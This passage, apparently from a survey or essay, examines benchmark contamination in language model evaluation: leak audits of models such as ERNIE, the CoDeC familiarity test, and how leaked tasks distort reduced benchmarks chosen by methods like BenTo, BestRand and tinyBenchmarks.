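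The audit then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. The average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 77.95% to 76.48% for DeepSeek, from 79.86% to 78.55% for Hy3, from 80.01% to 75.03% for MiMo, and from 85.17% to 68.55% for ERNIE, which dropped from first place to last.

The adjusted score gives a model no credit for leaked items that it could have solved without having seen them. An alternative is to leave the leaked items out, as Llama 3's estimates do. The published figures allow this calculation, and the table compares the two methods for ERNIE.

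| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items left out | Other three models, original scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100.0 (six items) | 76.4–98.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97.3 | 88.4–95.8 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86.5 | 71.7–85.3 |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50.2 | 47.5–50.9 |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 86.9 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 81.1–84.7 |
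| MATH-500 | 0.0% | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 56.4–69.2 |

On GSM8K, ERNIE solved 86.5% of the items it did not reproduce, so 17.2% greatly underestimates its ability. Its lead on MATH-500, where the audit found no leaks, also suggests that it is good at mathematics. Without the leaked items, its average across all 20 benchmarks would be about 84%, still the highest of the four models. That figure is probably too high, because the training data may also have included items that ERNIE did not reproduce. The leaks clearly make ERNIE's score unreliable, but whether it ranks first or last depends on how one adjusts for them.

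The clearest sign of inflation is on the science questions in GPQA-Main. ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly but only 50% of the others. The other three models scored close to 50% on the whole set. The leaked questions may be easier, and comparing the other models' scores on the same two groups would help check this.

The adjustment also depends on what counts as a match. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests and has its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% with the matching solution, so its adjusted score on the benchmark is still 78.7%. If reproducing the question alone counts as a match, that score falls to 1.2% and ERNIE's overall average to 60.9%.

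The smaller losses are partly an artefact. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that sees one can write the other without having trained on it. According to the audit, such matches are not evidence of leakage, but it still marks them wrong. They account for about a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss.

The leak rates are not directly comparable between benchmarks either, because the models could write up to 4,096 tokens after a GPQA question but only 256 after an MMLU question. The shorter limit left much less room to reveal further items.

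None of the prompts printed in the paper names its benchmark. A few examples in the right format were enough to start the recitation, so hiding the name would not have prevented it.

The audit also looked for leaks in finished agents, where the evidence is less direct. In 9 of 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in 1 of the 63. An automatic judge identified these cases, and some of the rules could have been guesses.

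### Testing familiarity with examples

A model can be familiar with a dataset without reproducing its text. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDeC, a test for this familiarity. It relies on the fact that examples in a prompt usually make a model more confident about the next item from an unseen dataset, because they show the format and style. A model that trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the examples may disrupt its memory of the item's exact wording.

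For each item x, CoDeC measures the average log-probability that the model gives to the item's tokens, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset:

Δ(x) = average log-probability with the example − average log-probability without it

The contamination score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. If an extra example lowers the model's confidence on 85 of 100 items, the score is 85%. The model never has to answer anything, but the tester needs its token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

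Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models with known training data, including Pythia and OLMo. The scores separated datasets the models had trained on from newer ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, partly because their items were so varied that one gave the model little information about the next. Zawalski and colleagues therefore treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

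The near-perfect separation could partly reflect differences in the material, since the seen datasets were parts of large training collections and the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news. A second experiment reduces this concern. Zawalski and colleagues trained four models on individual datasets, and the score for the dataset used in training rose above 90% each time.

CoDeC seems to detect familiarity with a type of text, and a high score does not show that a model has seen particular items. The familiarity may come from training on similar questions as well as from leaked ones. After training on some MMLU questions, a model also had a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen. During OLMo 7B's training, scores for its training datasets had risen sharply by step 10,000 of 477,000, when it could have seen only a small part of most of them.

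Zawalski and colleagues also used CoDeC to test more than 40 recent models on widely used benchmarks. Most scored well below the warning level, and the largest models generally had very low scores. A few were close to the warning level or stood out from other models on a particular benchmark. Contamination may therefore vary across models and tasks, which matters when a reduced benchmark keeps some tasks and drops others.

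### Descriptions without items

The deliberate contamination experiments show that training on test items with their answers can raise scores by ten points or more, depending on the model and the benchmark. They do not test guideline contamination, because every contaminated copy was trained on the items themselves. The audits cannot isolate it either, because a model that reproduces HumanEval problems was trained on those problems, and CoDeC does not show whether a model learned a dataset's style from its items or from similar texts.

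A researcher could test the effect of benchmark descriptions by training three copies of a model. The first would train on unrelated text, the second on descriptions of SST-2's sources, labels and published scores without any of its items, and the third on the labelled items. Each copy would then classify the test sentences with and without the name "SST-2" in the prompt. If the second copy beat the first only when the prompt included the name, the name would be helping it use the descriptions.

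The same method would work for models that select tasks. Researchers could train one copy of a model on descriptions of all the FLAN datasets and another on an equal amount of unrelated text, then have both rank the tasks by name. If the first copy chose more representative tasks, the result would directly support the explanation that Zhao and colleagues gave for GPT-4's results.

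## Comparing reduced and full benchmarks when models know the datasets

Researchers usually judge a reduced benchmark by how closely it reproduces the scores or rankings of the full one. But if some of the evaluated models trained on some of the tasks, that exposure inflates the full scores too. It follows arithmetically that a subset can reproduce the full scores almost perfectly and still give a wrong picture of the models.

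### Ability and contamination in the gap between scores

Suppose a model's score on task j is the sum

s_j = a_j + g_j

where a_j is the score the model would have had without exposure to the benchmark, and g_j is its gain from exposure. Let R be the model's average over the chosen tasks and F its average over all tasks. Then

R − F = (ā_chosen − ā_all) + (ḡ_chosen − ḡ_all)

where a bar means an average over tasks. The first bracket is the ability part of the gap, which is positive when the chosen tasks are easier for this model than the full set. The second is the contamination part, which is positive when the model gained more on the chosen tasks than on the full set. If the average gain is the same on both, the contamination part is zero, however large the gain is. NRMSE depends only on R − F and the size of F, so it cannot reveal inflation that the two scores share.

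Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. Without exposure to them, model A would score 60 on every task and model B would score 62. But A has trained on four famous tasks and gains 10 points on each.

| Tasks used | Score of A | Score of B | Leader | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 64 | 62 | A | 0 |
| Two famous | 70 | 62 | A | 0.067 |
| One famous, one obscure | 65 | 62 | A | 0.011 |
| Two obscure | 60 | 62 | B | 0.045 |

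The mixed pair has the lowest error, yet it ranks the weaker model first. The two obscure tasks give both models the right score, but their error is four times as high. A researcher who checks whether each pair preserves the full benchmark's ranking would rate the obscure pair worst, because it is the only one that reverses that ranking. A set of five tasks, two of them famous, would reproduce both full scores exactly, so it would have an NRMSE of zero and still rank the weaker model first. A small NRMSE is therefore evidence that a reduced benchmark agrees with the full one, but not that the full one is valid.

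Choosing tasks at random does not solve the problem. The chance that every chosen task is obscure is 60% for one task, 33% for two and 17% for three. As a random subset grows, its scores approach 64 and 62, so it tends to reproduce the wrong ranking more often.

The ranking goes wrong because only A was exposed. If B had gained 10 points on the same four tasks, the full scores would be 64 and 66, and B would rank first on every subset. The scores on a subset would still depend on how many famous tasks it contained.

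Something similar happens with real models. Wang and colleagues deliberately trained one copy of a model on six benchmarks and another on 1.2 million clean examples, about 120 times as many as the contaminated copy had. The clean copy leads by 61.2% to 53.3% over all six benchmarks, but the contaminated copy leads by seven or eight points on GPQA Diamond and Minerva Math. A reduced benchmark made of those two would reverse the ranking, and in this case the full benchmark's ranking would be the correct one.

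The usual tests of reduced benchmarks cannot distinguish between these cases. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), which compares ways of choosing datasets, always uses the full benchmark's ranking as the reference. That is sensible for a developer who only wants the same result for less money, but any error in the full ranking carries over into the comparison.

The sum is a simplification. Nobody can observe a and g separately for a released model, and training on a benchmark may teach a real skill, which arguably belongs in a. The gain is also limited, because a model that would score 95 without exposure can gain at most five points. This limit matters for methods such as BenTo, which choose tasks by how much a model's scores change.

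### Exposure in a matrix of transfer scores

BenTo uses a matrix to pick tasks, where each cell is one model's score on task j after seeing examples from task i. If that model was trained on task j, the effect on the matrix depends on how that training changes its scores.

If exposure adds the same gain to every cell in column j, centring removes that gain by subtracting the column's average, so BenTo would choose the same tasks as before.

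A constant gain is unlikely when scores are already high. Suppose instead that the model remembers a share h of the answers to task j, whichever examples come first, and answers the other questions as it would have done anyway. Each cell changes from Aᵢⱼ to h + (1 − h)Aᵢⱼ, and after centring it is

(1 − h) × (Aᵢⱼ − average of column j)

so the whole column shrinks by the factor 1 − h. In the earlier astronomy–virology example, memorising half the virology answers would raise the virology average from 40% to 70% and the score after astronomy examples from 43% to 71.5%, so the centred cell would shrink from +3 points to +1.5.

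BenTo compares two tasks by the distance between their rows, which adds up squared differences over all columns, so a column whose values are halved counts a quarter as much. In a ten-task matrix where two rows differ by four points in every column, four famous tasks supply 40% of the squared distance. If the model has memorised half the answers to those four, halving the values in their columns, their share falls to 14%. Similarity would then depend mainly on how examples affect the obscure tasks.

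A memorised task still counts in the selection, because it keeps its own row and one term in the sum that BenTo maximises. Dividing each column by its standard deviation would restore the weight of the memorised task's column, but would also magnify noise in a column with little real variation left.

Memory might also change the pattern within a column. The CoDeC test relies on extra examples making a model less confident about a dataset it trained on. If examples from some tasks disturb the model's memory more than examples from other tasks do, the differences within the column reflect that disturbance as well as transfer between tasks, and neither centring nor rescaling removes its effect.

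This applies only to the model that fills in the matrix, which was a Llama-2 model in the BenTo study. The evaluated models' exposure to the datasets cannot change which tasks BenTo picks, but it does change the scores researchers use to judge those picks.

### Choosing tasks from contaminated scores

Contamination can affect both stages of methods that choose tasks from many models' past scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) seems to be the only study that has varied contamination in such a selection. One of the study's score tables covers 5,452 models on MMLU's 57 tasks. Its main method uses the same facility-location idea as BenTo, but treats two tasks as similar if models that do well on one also do well on the other.

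In the simulation, Smola took one task from each of three score tables and raised the results of a randomly chosen 10% or 30% of the models on that task by 10% or 20% of the score range. The MMLU task was "Miscellaneous". Smola then recalculated the correlations and ran each selection method again, with 20 random draws for each combination.

When 30% of the models received the larger gain, facility location never ranked the inflated task among its first five choices in any of the three tables. On MMLU, the task fell from third place to a median of 14th. An entropy-based method moved it up from 57th place to a median of 10th. That method favours tasks whose scores are hard to predict from the tasks already chosen, and random inflation makes a task's scores harder to predict. Facility location favours tasks that predict others well, so it ranks a task lower when its scores become erratic.

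This is encouraging for facility location, but the simulation inflated one task at a time. Real exposure probably affects several famous tasks in the same models, for example those trained on FLAN. Suppose that scores on two tasks have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.8, and that 30% of models gain 20 points regardless of their ability. The gain adds 20² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 84 to a variance of 100. If only one task leaked, the correlation falls to

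80/√(100 × 184) ≈ 0.59

and if both leaked to the same models, it rises to

(80 + 84)/184 ≈ 0.89

The two leaked tasks now look like excellent substitutes for each other. Facility location could well keep one of them to represent the famous group, and predictions based on it would reproduce the inflated scores on the others in the group. Repeating Smola's simulation with several tasks inflated in the same models would show how often this happens.

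### The selector's own knowledge

The selector's knowledge of the datasets affects an evaluated model's reduced score only through the tasks the selector picks. This knowledge also makes name-only selection harder to beat on famous benchmarks. A method that only matches GPT-4 on MMLU or FLAN might therefore still be much better on a company's private benchmark, where GPT-4 does not recognise the task names. For the same reason, good choices by GPT-4 on FLAN would be very weak evidence that the company could trust it to choose among the private tasks.

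*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) distinguishes methods that use earlier evaluation results from those that use only information in the benchmark, such as the text of the prompts and descriptive labels. Name-only selection gives GPT-4 no scores, like methods in the second group, but GPT-4 may have memorised published scores for famous tasks. It would then have some of the information that the first group uses. It does not have this advantage on a new benchmark, even if the prompt is identical.

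Descriptive labels can help a selector even when the tasks have no famous names. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* describes each task by properties such as table size, subject and type of operation. The method picks the tasks whose past results best predict the full score, and when several are almost equally good, it takes the one that adds the most variety. On records of past tests at Microsoft, this reduced accuracy only slightly and often improved predictions for versions of the spreadsheet agent not used in the selection. Variety alone was not enough without past results, which suggests that a selector working only from descriptions would have done worse, at least on these tasks.

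Selecting tasks by name alone could also increase the effect of contamination in the evaluated models. If GPT-4 treats SST-2 as the typical sentiment task because it is the best known, its selection will favour tasks that other models have probably trained on. In the ten-task example, a selector that favours famous names would pick the pair that gives A a score of 70. This is only a possibility, since nobody has compared contamination in the tasks a model picked by name with contamination in the tasks it did not pick. FLAN would be better than MMLU for testing this, because MMLU's tasks were all released together and are probably closer in fame.

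### Small subsets and random ones

Most research on reduced benchmarks selects single questions, so the names of tasks play no part. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated MMLU scores from 100 questions with an average error of less than two percentage points. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is. In its simplest form, with one kind of ability, the probability that a model with ability θ answers question i correctly is

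p = 1/(1 + exp(−α_i θ + β_i))

where β_i reflects the question's difficulty and α_i how strongly the answer depends on ability. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted these values to the results of about 300 models. They grouped questions with similar values and kept the one closest to the centre of each group. A new model answers only those questions, and the formula predicts its answers to the others.

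The method also worked for somewhat newer models and for 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance and programming. But Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that fails simple questions and answers complicated ones correctly. Memorisation could produce that pattern. If a model has memorised the answer to a difficult question among the 100, its correct answer raises both the estimate of its ability and its predicted score on thousands of questions it never answered.

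A small published subset can also leak easily. Suppose a model would score 60% on MMLU, but then trains on the subset's 100 questions until it answers them all correctly. If it learns nothing else, its score on the subset rises to 100%, while its full MMLU score rises by only about 0.3 points. Drawing a new random subset for each test would avoid this risk.

Random subsets perform about as well as selected ones in any case. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* compared BenTo's three MMLU tasks, which contain 801 questions, with 801 random MMLU questions. The average error was 1.34 points for BenTo and 1.30 for the random questions. BenTo preserved the order of the models slightly better, and its rank correlation with the full benchmark (Kendall's tau) was 0.933, against 0.917 for the random questions. Both differences are within the margin of error.

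The study's main contribution is the minimum detectable ability difference, the smallest difference between two models on the full benchmark at which the subset ranks them in the same order at least 80% of the time. This was 1.5 points for both sets of 801 questions. On MMLU, it was 20 points with ten random questions and 12.5 points with ten chosen by the tinyBenchmarks method. With 500 questions, it was 2 points for both methods.

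This measure is more useful than an average error for comparing two models, because it ignores errors that affect both equally. It also shows the limits of very small tests. Among 32 similar models with eight billion parameters, 51% of pairs differed by no more than five points on MMLU-Pro, and no method could reliably rank such pairs with 25 questions.

It still measures agreement with the full benchmark. Model A scores two points higher than model B on the full ten-task benchmark, so a subset that can detect a difference of 1.5 points should usually put A first, and the measure would count that order as correct. The study checked its subsets against a separate half of each benchmark, and the results hardly changed when it selected questions from a benchmark as a whole. That rules out a lucky choice of questions, but a leaked benchmark has probably leaked in both halves. Newly written questions,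 like those of GSM1k when it was new, would be a better check.

In another comparison, using results for 395 models on 62 benchmarks, Smola found that whole benchmarks did significantly better than random questions when each model answered at least 800 questions. The difference from the BenTo result may arise because Smola predicted the score on every benchmark, while the comparison with BenTo was only of overall MMLU performance. Random questions provide the balanced mixture needed to estimate an overall score, but 800 of them spread over 62 benchmarks leave only about 13 for each on average, too few to estimate the score on any one of them reliably.

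### Unlucky random subsets

A random subset is usually good but occasionally very bad. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random is Almost Enough?*, trace the bad ones mainly to a shift that affects all models together, when a subset happens to contain too many easy or difficult questions. For k questions out of N and M evaluated models, they estimate the typical size of the shift as

s = c · σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), with c = √((N − k)/(k(N − 1)))

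Here σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores on single questions, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' scores on the same questions. If a tester draws 100 of 14,000 questions, σ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.2, the shift is typically 2.6 points for ten models and 2.2 points for an unlimited number. Adding models beyond ten hardly reduces the shift, because models tend to get the same questions right. Ling and colleagues attribute this to similar designs and overlapping training data. Exposure to the same benchmark items could have the same effect.

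Their method, BestRand, draws a pool of questions and runs a few "probe" models on it. It then draws many random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the probe models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The table gives the average error in percentage points over six subset sizes, from 2% to 50% of the questions.

| Benchmarks | Random | tinyBenchmarks method | BestRand |
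|---|---|---|---|
| 44 text benchmarks | 3.47 | 3.65 | 2.92 |
| 16 benchmarks with images or other media | 3.24 | 3.40 | 2.87 |
| 10 agent benchmarks | 6.14 | 6.27 | 5.43 |

BestRand improves on random choice by about half a point on average, but its larger benefit is avoiding the worst draws. Ling and colleagues report that it halves the risk of a large error compared with competing methods.

Contaminated probe models would make BestRand preserve the contamination. If model A were the only probe in the ten-task example and BestRand were choosing five whole tasks, it would search for a set on which A scores 64. That set has two famous tasks and three obscure ones, so it reproduces the full benchmark exactly and ranks the wrong model first. A clean probe's scores would not depend on whether a task is famous, so BestRand would choose between famous and obscure tasks by chance. Running BestRand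 with clean and contaminated copies of the same probe model would show the size of this effect on real benchmarks.

### Models unlike those used for selection

A subset chosen from older models' results may not suit newer ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one experiment, they split the models at random into one group for fitting the methods and another for testing them. In another, they fitted the methods to the weaker half of the models and tested them on the top 30%. Each tested model answered only 50 questions. The table shows the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

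| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions plus a regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from the other models how scores on the 50 questions relate to full scores. It works well for models like these and fails badly for stronger ones. Only AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) still beat the plain random average overall, doing so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. AIPW corrects the average on the 50 questions using predicted answers to the rest. If the predictions are useless for a particular model, the correction averages out to about zero and does little harm. Doubling the number of random questions worked even better for the stronger models, with an error of 3.1 points.

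Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also measured how similar each tested model was to the earlier ones, by how often they got the same questions right or wrong beyond what their overall scores would predict. Nearly every method except plain random sampling made larger errors on less similar models. A contaminated model may well be dissimilar, because it gets leaked questions right that earlier models of the same ability got wrong. A regression fitted to clean models could then predict its full score badly. Its average on a random sample of questions would be closer to that score, which is inflated by the contamination. No experiment has yet separated dissimilarity caused by contamination from dissimilarity caused by greater ability.

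The same problem can arise over time within one product. In the Microsoft study, running the full spreadsheet benchmark once took about four hours and cost roughly $1,000, so a subset that stayed reliable across versions would be valuable. But the subsets that the method chose from a short history predicted the results of much later versions poorly.

Scores on new kinds of task are also hard to predict. Smola left out one group of related benchmarks at a time, chose five from the others, and predicted scores on the missing group. In two collections, one for text embeddings and one pooled from nine leaderboards, the chosen benchmarks did no better than random ones. They did slightly better than random on MMLU, where performance on all subjects is closely related. A subset of famous datasets may therefore be a poor guide to performance on new kinds of task, even if it represents the famous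 collection well and none of the models has seen any of it.

### Removing suspect questions

Researchers can try to remove the questions that models have seen, rather than reproduce the full benchmark. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) removed questions that were too easy, too similar to others or probably contaminated. They counted a question as probably contaminated if seven leading open models, shown only the answer options, all picked the right one with a confidence above 0.8.

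This test flagged 4.4% of MMLU. Together with the other filters, it cut the benchmark by 43%, from 14,042 questions to 8,000. Scores fell, for example from 84.1% to 74.3% for Qwen2-72B, but the rankings hardly changed. For 29 models, Kendall's tau between the original and filtered rankings was 0.978, so only four or five of the 406 pairs of models changed order. Tau was 0.951 for ARC and 0.965 for CommonsenseQA.

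The stable rankings do not show that contamination was harmless. The filter removes a question as contaminated only if all seven models pass the test, so it removes mostly questions that they all know, which lowers every model's score by a similar amount. It misses questions that only some of the models have seen, and these can change a ranking. In the ten-task example, it would remove none of the leaked questions unless B could also pick out the answers. Models may also identify some answers from clues in the options, so a flagged question need not have leaked.

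Filtering also changes the mix of subjects. Gupta and colleagues removed 73% of the questions on high-school government and politics but only 12.6% of those on professional law. Professional law's share of MMLU therefore rises from about 11% to about 17%, if every question has equal weight. In the earlier sum, removing contaminated questions can change the ability part of a score as well as reduce the contamination part.

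Unusually for this field, Gupta and colleagues compared their subsets with an outside measure as well as with the full benchmark. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. The correlation between ARC scores and these ratings rose from 0.783 to 0.845 after filtering, whereas a random subset of the same size gave 0.774. On MMLU it rose only from 0.764 to 0.776, and on CommonsenseQA it fell slightly. The ARC result is promising, but the filter for easy questions removed far more of ARC than the contamination filter did, so it is unclear whether removing leaked questions helped. People's preferences are also an imperfect standard for a science test such as ARC.

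In *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026) address uneven exposure by seeking one shared set of questions that none of the evaluated models has seen. A separate clean set for each model would not allow a fair comparison, because one model's questions might be easier than another's.

Combining the separate sets does not work either. In a simulation with four models, Liu and colleagues aimed for at most 10% contamination in each model's set. The combined set was 76% contaminated when it included every question that looked clean for at least one model, and 37% contaminated when it included only those that looked clean for all four. The set shared by all four is smaller than each model's own set, so the contaminated questions that remain make up a larger share of it.

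Their method gives each question a value for each model, which is higher the more familiar the question looks compared with items known to be in the training data. It then uses the highest of these values, so one model that seems to know the question is enough to count against the question. A further correction allows for the highest of several values being large even by chance. In the simulation, this brought contamination down to 3.8%. On a real dataset, the method found 45% of the clean questions with the correction and 9% without it.

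The method needs the models' token probabilities and a set of similar items that all the models are known to have trained on, which is hard to obtain for closed models. It also tests only whether a model has seen a particular question. A model that has read the labelling rules or practised on thousands of similar questions could still have an advantage on every remaining question.

If the method worked perfectly in the ten-task example, it would keep only the six obscure tasks and give A 60 and B 62, which are the correct scores and ranking. But a different model leads on the full benchmark, and the NRMSE against the full scores is 0.045, so the method would appear to fail in a study that used those scores as its reference.
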